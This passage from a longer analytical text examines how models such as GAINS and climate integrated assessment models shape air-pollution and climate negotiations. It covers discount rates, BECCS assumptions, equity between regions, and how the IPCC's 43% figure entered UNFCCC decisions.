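IIASA has since extended RAINS into GAINS, which also covers greenhouse gases. In 2023 the convention's members decided to revise the Gothenburg Protocol again, and they are still negotiating. Spranger (2026), who chairs the negotiating group, reports in *Revision of the Gothenburg Protocol* that negotiators paused their preparations for bargaining over national commitments in December 2025 so that countries could check the GAINS baseline. The convention's modelling task force, TFIAM, had already asked governments, through the negotiating group, for more feedback on the data and assumptions (TFIAM, 2025). Between late February and May 2026 the modellers held 27 consultation meetings on the baseline with EU member states, according to the task force on emission inventories (TFEIP, 2026).

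The checks turned up disagreements that IIASA could not resolve. TFIAM's *Chairs report* (2026) records that the Dutch government expects its livestock numbers to fall, while the GAINS baseline includes no such fall. For Germany, GAINS projects less driving and a faster shift away from fossil fuels in industry than national experts expect. IIASA cannot alter these projections, which come from two other models, PRIMES for energy and CAPRI for farming. Governments therefore have much less control over these inputs than over their critical loads, and TFIAM has asked the European Commission to put national experts in touch with the PRIMES and CAPRI teams.

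The new negotiations also concern human health, so assumptions about population matter. AirClim's *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision* explains that the aim is to halve damage to health and ecosystems from 2015 levels by 2040, and that the calculation assumes a static population. But Europe's population will be older in 2040, and older people are more likely to die from polluted air.

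Suppose, using invented numbers, that polluted air caused 100 deaths in 2015 and that the same pollution would cause 120 in 2040 because the population will be older. If analysts ignore ageing, they will calculate that halving the deaths takes a 50% cut in harmful exposure. If they include it, reaching 50 deaths takes a cut of 1 − 50/120, or 58%. TFIAM confirms that counting demographic change requires stricter cuts. It considers a static population suitable for setting targets but not for comparing costs with benefits, because the costs in GAINS already reflect a changing population. AirClim expects the static assumption to produce fairly modest commitments for the EU, and suggests a 60% target as one way to make up for it.

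"Halving" is also ambiguous for ecosystems. It could apply to the most sensitive ones or to those of medium sensitivity, and applying it to the most sensitive would require much larger cuts in ammonia, mostly from farms.

Fairness is again an open question. To encourage more countries to ratify, modellers tested several ways to narrow the cost gap between western Europe and the countries to the east and south-east. Spranger's list of options includes a cap on each country's costs as a share of its GDP. None of the tested approaches gained much support. In statements in the Council of the EU's *Convention on Long Range Transboundary Air Pollution (CLRTAP)* (2026), the EU and its member states warned of "scenario fatigue" and asked the modellers to examine equity only after finishing the main scenarios. Fewer scenarios would make the talks easier to follow, but delegates will have been using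 the cost-minimising figures as their reference for months before anyone looks at equity.

The EU also suggested that countries with poor emission inventories could start with interim targets based on GAINS. Those countries would then rely most on the model while having the least data to challenge it with.

Negotiators now have more ways to check the results. *HTAP3-OPNS* (Butler 2026) describes a project in which researchers run the GAINS scenarios through several atmospheric models to see how far the results differ. This independently tests the atmospheric science, but not the cost data or the baseline emissions. In TFIAM's preliminary comparison, benefits exceeded costs in every scenario, even though it did not yet count the health effects of ozone. Under Spranger's timetable, the heads of delegation were to discuss national commitments in October 2026, and the convention's Executive Body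 was to continue the talks from 7 to 10 December. TFIAM expects negotiations to last until 2028.

### Why other talks may not go the same way

Much of what the delegates needed to know about acid rain was measurable. Monitoring stations recorded what fell, chemists could test the soil, and companies already sold equipment that removes sulphur from smoke. A serious error about where pollution lands would have shown up within years. By contrast, delegates at UNCLOS III had no working seabed mine to check their estimates against, and talks on AI would begin without any agreed way to measure the harm a system may do. Even in Europe, the hardest disputes have been over things that nobody could measure, such as future energy use and a fair division of costs.

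The politics were unusually favourable as well. The convention has a few dozen members, mostly European. Björkbom recalled that many governments in central and eastern Europe wanted to join the EU and knew they would have to adopt its environmental laws. Few ministers pressed for quick results, which gave scientists and negotiators time to learn. The parties also accepted different terms for eastern Europe, western Europe and North America. A global treaty would have more members with less in common, and its ministers would be less patient if the subject were urgent.

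Björkbom also described the network of experts as something of a "closed shop", which he thought essential at the start but possibly dangerous later. The same small group built the model, reviewed it and advised governments on it, so newcomers with different ideas had little chance to influence its assumptions. In 2000, he wondered whether new scientists would bring new approaches and whether the members would be willing to reopen the strategy.

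Whether parties accept a model also depends on where they are. Hordijk observes in *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* (1991) that Europeans and North Americans had different attitudes to using models to assess acid rain, although the chemistry was the same on both continents.

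## How assumptions determine the results of climate-economy models

European governments supplied much of the data in RAINS and spent years checking the rest. Climate negotiators have less control over the integrated assessment models (IAMs) they rely on, because research teams choose nearly all the inputs. Two of those choices affect the results especially strongly. A high discount rate makes it look cheap to emit now and remove carbon dioxide from the air later. Minimizing global cost puts many of the emissions cuts in poorer regions without settling who pays for them.

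### From population to a pathway

Modellers start with assumptions about population and income. Most teams take both from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five scenarios of how the world may develop, each with numerical projections. They most often use SSP2, a "middle-of-the-road" scenario in which economies keep growing and inequality falls moderately.

Income then drives energy demand, because richer people heat more rooms, travel further and buy more goods. The modeller lists the technologies that can meet that demand, with the cost and efficiency of each, the year it becomes available and a limit on how fast industry can build it. Another part of the model divides the world's land among food, forests and energy crops, using assumptions about yields.

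Next, the modeller sets a climate limit, often as a carbon budget, which is the total carbon dioxide that the world may emit over a period, after subtracting removals. Finally, the program searches for the cheapest way to meet the demand within the budget. It minimises the sum of C_it / (1 + r)^t over all regions and years, where C_it is what region i spends in year t and r is the discount rate. The result is a pathway, which gives emissions, energy use and a carbon price for every region and period.

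Some models, such as REMIND and MESSAGE, solve for all years at once, as if a planner in 2020 knew the prices of 2090. Others, such as IMAGE and GCAM, move forward one period at a time. Users of these models often enter a carbon price that rises at the discount rate, so the discount rate affects their results too.

Economists call these models process-based because they represent individual technologies and land uses. Cost-benefit models, such as William Nordhaus's DICE, are much smaller and need no climate limit. DICE puts a money value on the damage from warming and finds the point at which a further cut in emissions would cost more than the damage it prevents. The amount of warming at that point therefore depends partly on the discount rate. Energi og Klima's *Have we discounted our future* reports that policies that maximise economic welfare may lead to 3.5°C of warming by 2100. *The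 role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions* (Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues, 2019) reports that DICE typically limits warming to 2°C or less only with very low discount rates.

A process-based model takes the temperature limit as an input, and the discount rate affects when the world cuts emissions and how much carbon dioxide it removes afterwards. These runs typically leave out the damage from climate change, so temperatures can pass the limit and come back down by 2100 with no harm counted for the people who live through the hotter decades.

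### A tonne now or a tonne in fifty years

The main removal technology in IAMs is bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Farmers grow crops or trees, which absorb carbon dioxide. A power station or fuel plant uses them for energy, captures the carbon dioxide and pumps it underground.

Suppose cutting a tonne of emissions costs $100 now and removing a tonne in 50 years will cost $200. Both have the same effect on a carbon budget that runs to 2100, so the model compares $100 with the present value of the later cost, 200 / (1 + r)^50, where r is the discount rate.

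| Discount rate | Present value of removing a tonne in 50 years | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $122 | Cut now |
| 1.4% | $100 | Equal |
| 2% | $74 | Remove later |
| 3.5% | $36 | Remove later |
| 5% | $17 | Remove later |

The choice between cutting a tonne now for $100 and removing it in 50 years for $200 reverses at a discount rate near 1.4%, because money growing at that rate doubles in 50 years. At 5%, cutting now is cheaper only if removal will cost more than about $1,150 a tonne ($100 × 1.05^50). *A deep dive into the modelling assumptions for biomass with carbon capture* (Butnar, Li and colleagues, 2020), a review of six leading IAMs, cites an expert estimate of $100 to $200 a tonne for BECCS in 2050. At 5%, later removal is cheaper at either end of that range.

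A full model includes both cheap and expensive cuts. At a 5% discount rate, the cheapest plan in the example makes every cut that costs less than $17 today and leaves the rest to BECCS later, as far as land for energy crops, underground storage and time to build the plants allow. The assumed limits on BECCS therefore affect the plan more than its assumed price does.

Emmerling and colleagues tested the effect on WITCH, an IAM from Italy. They ran it 168 times, combining eight discount rates from 1% to 8%, seven carbon budgets, and three options for carbon removal. The options were no removal technology, BECCS alone, and BECCS with direct air capture, which uses machines to extract carbon dioxide from the air. The table shows two runs with both technologies and a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes up to 2100, which is in the range for 1.5°C to 2°C.

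| | 5% discount rate | 2% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2020, per tonne | $21 | $55 |
| Carbon price in 2100, per tonne | $1,093 | $289 |
| Year when net emissions reach zero | 2072 | 2079 |
| Budget overshoot | 46% | 16% |

The overshoot is total net-negative emissions as a share of the carbon budget, so the lower discount rate avoids about 300 billion tonnes of removal. The carbon prices follow a rule from the economics of mining. In the cheapest plan, the price has to rise at about the discount rate, because otherwise moving emissions from one year to another would save money. Over 80 years, a price of $21 growing by 5% a year reaches about $1,040, and $55 growing by 2% reaches about $270, both close to the WITCH results.

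Under the 5% plan, the world reaches net zero seven years sooner because it emits more in the early decades and must then remove the excess. A negotiator who compared the two plans by the net-zero dates in the table would wrongly conclude that the 5% plan is more ambitious.

The effect of the discount rate also depends on which removal technologies the model includes. Across all the runs, each extra percentage point on the rate raised the overshoot by 1.6 percentage points without the two removal technologies, by 5.7 with BECCS alone, and by 11.7 with both. A modeller who tested the rate only in a version without removals would conclude that it had little effect.

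### Which discount rate to use

Butnar and colleagues found that most of the models they reviewed use a discount rate of 5%, while their own, TIAM-UCL, usually uses 3.5%. The usual argument for a substantial rate is that people in the future will be richer. Economists often write the rate as r = δ + ηg, where δ is the yearly discount applied only because someone lives later, g is the growth of income per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With δ at 1%, η at 2 and g at 2%, the rate is 5%. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and g at 1.3%, which gives 1.4%, the rate at which the two options in the example cost the same.

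Emmerling and colleagues argue for lower discount rates than modellers use. Economists recommend risk-free, long-term public interest rates for problems like climate change, and surveys of experts give values of 2% to 3%. A high rate is also hard to reconcile with a strict climate target, because a cost-benefit model using that rate would not recommend so strict a target. A high rate also shifts the burden of mitigation to later generations, who will also suffer most of the damage from climate change.

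Part of the disagreement arises because IAMs use one discount rate for two purposes. The rate describes how investors choose between, say, a gas plant and a wind farm, and 5% is a reasonable estimate of the return they expect. It also weighs the interests of people in 2020 against those of people in 2090, an ethical question that cannot be settled by looking at market interest rates. Emmerling and colleagues note that some economists want to separate the two purposes, but that in practice IAMs use a single rate.

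Results also depend on when the climate limit applies. If it applies only in 2100, the cheapest plan can exceed it for decades and remove the excess carbon dioxide later. If it applies to peak warming, the plan has much less room to exceed it. Johansson, Azar and colleagues (2020), in *The role of negative carbon emissions in reaching the Paris climate targets*, found in two IAMs that the amount of net-negative emissions depends largely on how the modeller represents the target. Two governments could therefore agree on "2°C" and still have very different plans in mind.

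All of this assumes that removal will work. If it doesn't, the early emissions will already be in the air. Carbon Brief's *Emissions should fall ‘twice as fast’ in case negative emissions fail* (2021) treats that risk as a reason to cut faster now. An optimiser that solves all years together does not hedge this way, because it treats future removals as certain.

### What the models assume about BECCS

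The policy institute Chatham House reports that 81 of the 90 scenarios in the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C relied on removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. One way to do this is bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), which burns or processes plant material for energy and stores the carbon dioxide released. When Butnar and colleagues wrote, BECCS plants were removing about 1 million tonnes a year. Most pathways that fit the Paris Agreement need BECCS to remove 3 to 7 billion tonnes a year by 2050, at least 3,000 times as much.

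The models differ widely on how much land energy crops would use. For the same SSP2 scenario with a strict climate limit, energy crops cover 225 million hectares in IMAGE and 1,100 million in GCAM, more than three times the area of India. IMAGE keeps these crops off land that farmers use for food. Assumed yields by 2100 are 11 dry tonnes a hectare in IMAGE and GCAM and 21 in REMIND and AIM, a Japanese model, so the same harvest would need almost twice as much land in IMAGE and GCAM. Estimates of how much carbon dioxide the world could store underground range from 320 billion to 50,000 billion tonnes.

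All six models in the review count bioenergy as carbon-neutral because they assume that new plants will reabsorb the carbon dioxide released by harvesting and burning. Butnar and colleagues note that for wood, reabsorption can take anywhere from no time to hundreds of years. They also cite an estimate that counting 15 kilograms of emissions per gigajoule of biomass would reduce the calculated effectiveness of bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) by a fifth.

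Some technical assumptions look optimistic compared with trial results. Chatham House estimates that power generation with BECCS is 20% to 25% efficient, based on tests with wood pellets, while four IAMs assumed 26% to 36% for 2020. A plant that is 20% efficient needs 50% more wood than one that is 30% efficient to produce the same electricity. Modellers have corrected some of these figures. The GCAM team, for example, cut its assumed efficiency from 41.6% to between 18% and 25%.

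Butnar and colleagues also assessed how easily an outsider could find such assumptions. They read each model's published documents without contacting the other teams, and gave each item one point if it was clearly documented, half a point if it was partly documented, and none if it was missing.

| Subject | Share of the maximum score |
|---|---|
| General settings, such as the discount rate and carbon price | Over 80% for every model |
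| Supply of biomass | Over 60% |
| Costs of BECCS | 60% to 80% |
| BECCS technology | 10% to 60% |
| Transport and storage of carbon dioxide | Below 40% |

The scores measure how well teams document their assumptions, and a well-documented assumption can still be wrong. The reviewers also documented one of the six models themselves and scored it by the same rules. The ranking is still informative. The discount rate, which may affect BECCS more than anything else in the list, is among the best-documented items, yet Emmerling and colleagues found that researchers hardly discussed it when they turned climate targets into pathways. Few examined how the results would change if the rate were 2% instead of 5%.

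### Where the cheapest cuts are

Like RAINS, most IAMs minimise total cost, but their regions differ much more in wealth than European countries do. Suppose a person in a rich region earns $50,000 a year, a person in a poor region earns $5,000, and together they have to cut four tonnes of emissions. Each tonne costs $100 to cut in the rich region and $50 in the poor one. The cheapest plan makes all four cuts in the poor region, for $200. Without compensation, this plan costs the poor person 4% of their annual income and the rich person nothing.

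Compensation can make this plan benefit both people. If the rich person pays the poor one $300, the poor person ends up $100 ahead, and the rich person saves $100 compared with making the cuts at home. Economists defend the least-cost objective this way, as with RAINS. But the defence holds only if the payments are made, and modellers' estimates of them range from a few hundred billion to trillions of dollars. *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures* (Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include many leading modellers, acknowledges that transfers on this scale face political opposition.

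In climate-economy models, cheap emissions cuts tend to be in poorer regions. A growing economy can build a wind farm instead of a new coal plant, while a rich country has to scrap plants that still work. The models include the cost of equipment but largely leave out whether a country can borrow cheaply or has the institutions to manage the change. As a result, the regions where cuts look cheapest in the models are often the least able to make them.

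A less visible choice is how much weight to give the welfare of rich and poor regions. An extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so a model that maximised the world's total welfare would recommend enormous payments from rich regions to poor ones. Modellers usually prevent this with Negishi weights, which count the welfare of richer regions more heavily, so that no transfer improves the total. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, a person on $50,000 counts ten times as much as a person on $5,000. Two Indian researchers, Kanitkar and Jayaraman, object in *Climate Justice and Equitable Futures* (2025) that these weights freeze today's inequality. Modellers can fairly reply that governments never asked them to redistribute the world's income, but delegates should know that the weights are a modelling choice.

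### Incomes and energy in 2050

In *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman (2024), from the same Indian group, analysed 556 scenarios from the report that limit warming to 1.5°C or 2°C and divide the world into ten regions. They found that today's inequalities in income, energy use and emissions continue in 2050 in every scenario.

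*Equity Assessment of Global Mitigation Pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Jayaraman, Kanitkar and Mythri, 2023) reports that average income per person in the scenarios is about $9,000 in Sub-Saharan Africa and $18,000 in South Asia in 2050. The world average in the scenarios was already about $14,000 in 2020. In the 1.5°C scenarios, yearly consumption of goods and services per person is $3,000 in Sub-Saharan Africa and $59,000 in North America, nearly 20 times as much.

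In these models, North Americans also use six to eight times as much energy per person in 2050 as people in Sub-Saharan Africa and about five times as much as South Asians. The totals include wind and solar power, so the carbon limit cannot fully explain the gap. The more important reason is that modelled energy use closely follows income, and modellers set low incomes for poor regions in advance.

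The carbon limit affects fossil fuel use and carbon removal more directly. Sub-Saharan Africa makes the largest percentage cut in fossil fuel use between 2020 and 2050 and burns no coal by 2050. In the 1.5°C scenarios, developing countries carry out 65% to 85% of the removals made before the world reaches net zero. Kanitkar and Jayaraman report that when the limit loosens from 1.5°C to 2°C, fossil fuel use per person in 2050 rises in rich regions and changes little in the regions that use the least energy. They add that large-scale removal on land raises the number of people at risk of hunger, because the models do not include food security as a constraint.

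These findings weaken the usual defence of discounting, which is that later generations will be richer. That justifies leaving costs to them only if the people who bear the costs are richer than the people who postponed them. A person in Sub-Saharan Africa with $9,000 in 2050 will be much poorer than the North American who postponed a cut in 2020. If poor regions carry out most of the removals and nobody pays them, the delay passes costs from richer people to poorer ones.

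Kanitkar and Jayaraman have also built alternatives. In one, they kept global emissions between 2020 and 2050 at about 487 billion tonnes, almost the same as in the IPCC's median 1.5°C scenario, but gave developed countries more of the early cuts. In another, they let every country move towards 75 gigajoules of energy per person by 2050 while staying within a fair share of the carbon budget. Germany would then have to reach net zero by 2039 for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.7°C. These exercises show that a fairer division is arithmetically possible, but not that Germany could reach net zero that quickly, which is the sort of question IAMs were designed to examine.

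### Who runs the models

Pachauri and colleagues describe the modelling groups as mainly based in Europe, North America and Japan. By Kanitkar and Jayaraman's count, two teams produced 49% of the 556 scenarios. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, home of the REMIND model, accounted for 26%, and IIASA's MESSAGE for 23%. The Brazilian model COFFEE contributed 6%. IIASA also managed the database that held the scenarios, which Kanitkar and Jayaraman consider a possible conflict of interest. Pielke, in *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee*, estimates that the whole community has perhaps 200 people in about 15 institutions. Pielke is a persistent critic of how the IPCC uses scenarios, but his estimate fits the other evidence.

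A team's location matters because assumptions that seem natural to one group may go unchallenged. Pachauri and colleagues, most of whom work in well-funded institutions in richer countries, say this about themselves and give continuous economic growth as an example of such an assumption. A team's location does not show that its results are wrong.

The rules for submitting scenarios further limited which ones the IPCC considered. Teams submitted 2,425 scenarios, and the IPCC assessed 1,202 of them in detail. To qualify, a scenario had to come from a model, run to 2100, cover energy and land, and use economic and population projections that past trends could justify. These conditions are sensible for estimating warming, but a study that divided a carbon budget fairly and stopped at 2050 could not qualify. The rules therefore excluded some of the scenarios that would have differed most from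 the rest.

### How the modellers reply

Modellers say that their scenarios are not forecasts, and the IPCC likewise calls them "neither predictions nor forecasts". It adds that most make no explicit assumptions about global equity. Around half assume that the world cuts emissions wherever it is cheapest, and the rest include existing policies or action that differs by region and sector. The number of scenarios showing an outcome doesn't indicate how likely that outcome is, because teams submit whatever their projects produce. Kanitkar and Jayaraman accept that the scenarios began as descriptions, but object that readers now treat them as instructions, including governments that have cited averages from them in UN decisions. A better disclaimer probably won't resolve this objection, because it concerns how the models are used.

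Modellers have also produced scenarios with little or no BECCS. In the WITCH experiment, 56 of the 168 runs had neither BECCS nor direct air capture. The solver failed in only four of the 168 runs, so at least 52 of those 56 stayed within the budget. The initial carbon price without the two technologies averaged about 2.8 times the price with both. Butnar and colleagues also mention a version of MESSAGE that meets the 1.5°C target without removal technologies by reducing energy demand, and IMAGE runs that test changes in diet and lifestyle. Large-scale BECCS is therefore one option among several, and a delegate who hears that 1.5°C "requires" it should ask which discount rate and demand projection the claim is based on.

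How common low-demand scenarios are depends on the definition. Chatham House cites research that found a substantial fall in energy use by 2100 in only 5% of the IPCC's scenarios. Scheifinger, Brutschin and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring patterns of distributional justice in global climate change mitigation scenarios*, sorted 574 scenarios by their main strategy and classed 45% as relying on carbon removal, 34% on lower demand and 21% on renewables. The two counts are compatible because a scenario can belong to the lower-demand group without energy use falling far below today's level.

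Scheifinger and colleagues also tested the scenarios against five ideas of fairness: raising the total for everyone, helping the worst-off most, reducing inequality, bringing everyone above a minimum, and keeping everyone below a maximum. They turned each idea into a numerical test and applied it to energy for housing, energy for transport, and meat consumption. Between 71% and 94% of scenarios passed at least one test for energy, depending on the type of energy and the strictness of the thresholds. Scenarios most often gave priority to the worst-off and least often limited high consumption.

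This and the Indian studies can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. If a poor region's energy use rises from 10 to 20 units per person while a rich region's falls from 100 to 95, the scenario gives priority to the worst-off because only the poor region gains. The rich region still uses almost five times as much. Passing one test out of five is also a low standard.

Scheifinger and colleagues found no sign that the type of model prevents any of the five patterns, and attribute the results mainly to the story that modellers start from, usually SSP2. If that is right, teams could produce much fairer distributions of energy with their current software by entering different incomes and minimum levels of consumption. Their test did not cover where emissions fall fastest, and the least-cost objective is still the more likely cause of that pattern.

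Pachauri and colleagues calculate that income inequality falls about twice as fast in SSP2 as it has in recent years. A modeller can reasonably call that a generous projection for poor countries, but if governments adopted SSP2 as a plan, Africa would still be far behind.

Modellers have made progress on openness. Butnar and colleagues note that the GCAM and MESSAGE teams publish their code and train outsiders to use it, and that model comparisons have made many technical assumptions visible. They add that running these models and fully understanding their assumptions takes a great deal of time, and that funders seldom pay for documentation. In practice, most delegations therefore could not examine the published code.

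Recent work also puts fairness into the calculation. *Fairness considerations in global mitigation investments* (2022) compares the investment each region needs under least-cost scenarios with what it would contribute under principles such as responsibility for past emissions and ability to pay, and concludes that current finance is inadequate and unfair. Pachauri and colleagues list newer scenarios in which poor countries catch up faster, and model runs with different carbon prices for different regions. They also describe how the EU's scientific advisers judged existing scenarios for feasibility and fairness, then recommended cutting emissions to 90% to 95% below 1990 levels by 2040, a larger cut than in the median scenario. The EU could do this because it has its own experts and accepted that its past emissions were large.

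Other proposals would let outsiders choose the assumptions. Scheifinger and colleagues showed 24 people simplified graphs of energy use in different regions and asked which was fairest. They most often chose the graph in which energy use became equal across regions, but more of them explained their choices by mentioning a minimum for everyone or a limit on high consumption than equality itself. The sample is far too small to be representative, but the study shows that people without technical training can choose a model's goals if someone draws the options for them.

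These changes are at an early stage. The limits of IAMs were still publicly disputed in May 2026, when Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reported that misinformation was distorting the debate. Pachauri and colleagues write that modellers have proposed objectives other than least cost, but that few teams use them yet. Most fairness studies still take a finished least-cost pathway and then work out who should pay for it.

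## How model results enter IPCC summaries and UNFCCC decisions

Delegates to the climate talks work with a handful of numbers that IPCC authors calculate from a scenario database, which few delegates ever open. Governments then write these numbers into decisions under the UN climate convention, the UNFCCC. One of the best known is 43%, the amount by which global greenhouse gas emissions fall between 2019 and 2030 in a typical scenario that limits warming to 1.5°C. Nearly 200 governments adopted it in Dubai in December 2023 as part of the first global stocktake, a review of collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years.

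### From 2,266 scenarios to one number

The IPCC assesses scenarios but does not produce them. For its Sixth Assessment, published between 2021 and 2023, research teams had 22 months to upload theirs to a database at IIASA, the institute that developed RAINS. A scenario qualified if a peer-reviewed journal had accepted the study by 11 October 2021, or if the IPCC approved the report it came from. The database holds 3,131 scenarios, some of which cover only one country or sector. *The IPCC Sixth Assessment Report WGIII climate assessment of mitigation pathways* (Kikstra, 2022) reports 2,266 with global results, while other accounts give 2,425.

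IPCC authors then vetted the global scenarios by comparing their figures for about 2020 with real data. These were the main tests:

| Quantity | Accepted range | Scenarios outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and wind electricity, 2020 | within 50% of 8.51 exajoules | 377 |
| Nuclear electricity, 2020 | within 30% of 9.77 exajoules | 266 |
| Methane emissions, 2019 | within 20% of 379 million tonnes | 139 |
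| Carbon dioxide captured from energy use, 2020 | up to 250 million tonnes | 77 |
| Total energy supply, 2020 | within 20% of 578 exajoules | 73 |
| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, 2019 | within 20% of 37.6 billion tonnes | 55 |

About three quarters of the scenarios passed. The IPCC authors set the thresholds by judgement. The tests are a sensible way to catch reporting errors and outdated starting points, but they cover only the recent past, so a scenario with the right amount of wind power in 2020 and an implausible amount of BECCS in 2080 would pass.

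Of the scenarios that passed, 1,202 had enough emissions data for a temperature estimate. The authors adjusted each scenario's starting emissions to match historical records, filled in missing gases, and ran the results through three simple climate models that calculate a range of possible warming. They then grouped the scenarios by temperature. The strictest group contains 97 scenarios with a better than even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C with "no or limited overshoot", meaning that temperatures exceed 1.5°C by at most about 0.1°C before coming back down.

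The 43% is the median of that group of scenarios. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* reports it with a range that excludes the highest and lowest 5%.

| Cut in emissions from 2019 | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C group, all greenhouse gases | 43% (34–60) | 60% (49–77) | 84% (73–98) |
| 1.5°C group, carbon dioxide only | 48% (36–69) | 65% (50–96) | 99% (79–119) |
| 2°C group, all greenhouse gases | 21% (1–42) | 35% (22–55) | 64% (53–77) |

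Scenarios in the 1.5°C range cut global emissions by 34% to 60% from 2019 levels by 2030. This range depends on which scenarios modelling teams happened to submit, so it is not a margin of error. Suppose five scenarios cut emissions by 34%, 40%, 43%, 50% and 60%, with a median of 43%. If one team adds two more runs, at 52% and 55%, the median rises to 50% without any new knowledge about the climate. This is a practical concern because two teams produced about half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C or 2°C.

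### What governments can change in a summary

Delegates from the IPCC's member governments go through the draft summary line by line, and every sentence needs consensus. The scientists who wrote the longer report can refuse wording that contradicts it, so no government can change a figure of 43% to 30%. But delegates can leave a finding out or attach a condition to it.

At the approval session in Berlin in 2014, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary. The figures stayed in the longer documents, which far fewer ministers read. *The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) cites the political scientist David Victor, who helped write the underlying report and argued that the approved summary hid the costs of climate policy and who would win or lose from it.

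The 2023 summary gives the 43% cut as a global figure, with no regional breakdown. The table carries a warning that the pathways depend on the modellers' assumptions, especially in their results for particular sectors and regions. Developing countries had good reason to want such a warning, because least-cost models put many of the cuts in poorer regions. Governments tend to approve global totals more readily because a total does not single out any of them.

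### How the range disappeared

*Global stocktake outcome adopted over North-South divide* (Bomzan and Raman, 2023) traces how the figure changed from one climate conference to the next. Bomzan and Raman write for Third World Network, a group of NGOs that generally supports developing countries' positions. The Belém row comes from the text of the 2025 conference (UNFCCC, 2025).

| Conference | Cut by 2030 | Compared with | Net zero carbon dioxide |
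|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow, 2021 | 45%, carbon dioxide only | 2010 | around mid-century |
| Sharm el-Sheikh, 2022 | 43%, all greenhouse gases | 2019 | no date in the same sentence |
| Dubai, 2023 | 43%, and 60% by 2035 | 2019 | by 2050 |
| Belém, 2025 | 43%, and 60% by 2035 | 2019 | by 2050 |

The change from 45% to 43% mostly reflects a later base year and a wider set of gases, rather than a weaker target. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions were about a tenth higher in 2019 than in 2010, so a 45% cut from 2010 levels is a cut of about 50% from 2019 levels (1 − 55/110). The newer scenarios give a 48% cut in carbon dioxide from 2019 levels, which is almost the same.

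None of these texts includes a range. The Dubai text, UNFCCC's *First global stocktake* (2023), also drops other qualifications. The IPCC summary describes emissions in modelled pathways with a better than even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. In paragraph 27 of the decision, governments recognised that staying within this limit "requires" a 43% cut, without mentioning the odds. Strictly speaking this is wrong, because about half of the 97 scenarios stay within the limit with a smaller cut. Governments also changed the date for net zero carbon dioxide from the "early 2050s" to "by 2050".

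They were much more careful in the preceding paragraph, on when global emissions should peak. There they kept the words "based on global modelled pathways and assumptions" and added that a global peak before 2025 did not mean that every country had to peak by then. Both findings come from the same group of scenarios. They were probably treated differently because a developing country could see a peaking date as a limit on its own growth, while a global percentage let every government think that others would make most of the cuts.

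Nobody has published a reason for leaving out the range. According to Bomzan and Raman, delegates in Dubai never negotiated the text directly with one another. The Emirati presidency consulted governments separately, concentrating on the most contested paragraphs, and put the final version to the conference on the last morning. The number had already appeared without a range at Sharm el-Sheikh. A range would also have given each side its own figure to quote, 34% for governments that wanted to do less and 60% for those that wanted others to do more.

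Leaving out the range did not affect the stocktake's main conclusion. Governments noted that their existing pledges would cut emissions by only 2% by 2030, or by 5.3% if poorer countries received all the support their fuller pledges depended on. Both figures are far below the bottom of the range. The omission would matter more if pledges came close to the figure in the decision, because a 38% cut would fall short of it even though some scenarios in the 1.5°C group cut emissions by no more than that.

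The 43% figure is also out of date. In most of these pathways, the world starts cutting emissions around 2020. Spread over ten years, a 43% cut means a fall of about 5.5% a year. If emissions stay at the 2019 level until 2025, they must then fall by about 10.6% a year to reach the same level by 2030, and total emissions will still be higher than in the pathways. Governments in Belém repeated the 43% figure at the end of 2025 without adjusting it.

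### Carbon removal before Paris

Negotiators had already drawn on the models for a longer-term goal in Article 4.1 of the Paris Agreement (2015), where governments aim for "a balance between anthropogenic emissions by sources and removals by sinks" in the second half of the century. The goal includes removals partly because of a choice scientists had made eight years earlier.

Beck and Mahony describe how the IPCC changed the way it gets its scenarios. Until 2007 its main scenarios left out climate policy. In 2006 the panel decided to stop producing scenarios itself and ask modellers to supply them, so that it would not be judging its own work. Experts meeting in September 2007 then picked a small set of pathways, each defined by its radiative forcing in 2100, meaning the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap per square metre of the earth's surface.

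The dispute was over whether the lowest pathway should end at 2.9 watts per square metre or at 2.6, which gave a better chance of staying below 2°C. Only one team had produced a 2.6 pathway, and it doubted whether the pathway was technically feasible. Malte Meinshausen, Bill Hare and others argued that leaving it out would itself prescribe policy, because scientists would then never assess that future. A committee examined the assumptions and calculations, and four modelling groups produced 2.6 pathways to check the result. All four relied on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). The committee called the assumptions about technology and institutions very challenging but recommended the pathway, which became known as RCP2.6.

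Reproducing a result in four models shows that none of them contains an obvious mistake. It gives little evidence that anyone can build BECCS on that scale, because the models share the assumption that it will be available.

The European Union had backed a 2°C limit since the 1990s and was asking modellers for low pathways, so governments did not get the goal from RCP2.6. The UN conference in Cancún adopted the limit in 2010. The need to balance emissions and removals comes from physics rather than economic models, since stopping warming at any level requires at least net zero carbon dioxide, according to the IPCC summary. The models gave governments a rough date for that balance, the impression that 2°C was still within reach, and a reason to count on removing carbon later. Beck and Mahony conclude that RCP2.6 had a significant effect on the Paris negotiations. That is plausible, but many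 governments wanted an ambitious text for other reasons, so it is hard to know how different Article 4.1 would have been without RCP2.6.

### A target before the scenarios

In Paris, governments also agreed to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C, as small island states had long demanded, and invited the IPCC to report on what this would involve. Hansson, Anshelm and colleagues (2021), in *Boundary Work and Interpretations in the IPCC Review Process*, point out that very few scenarios at the time showed the goal as achievable. Many scientists considered it unrealistic. Modellers then pushed their models to find pathways that met it, and the IPCC published its special report in October 2018.

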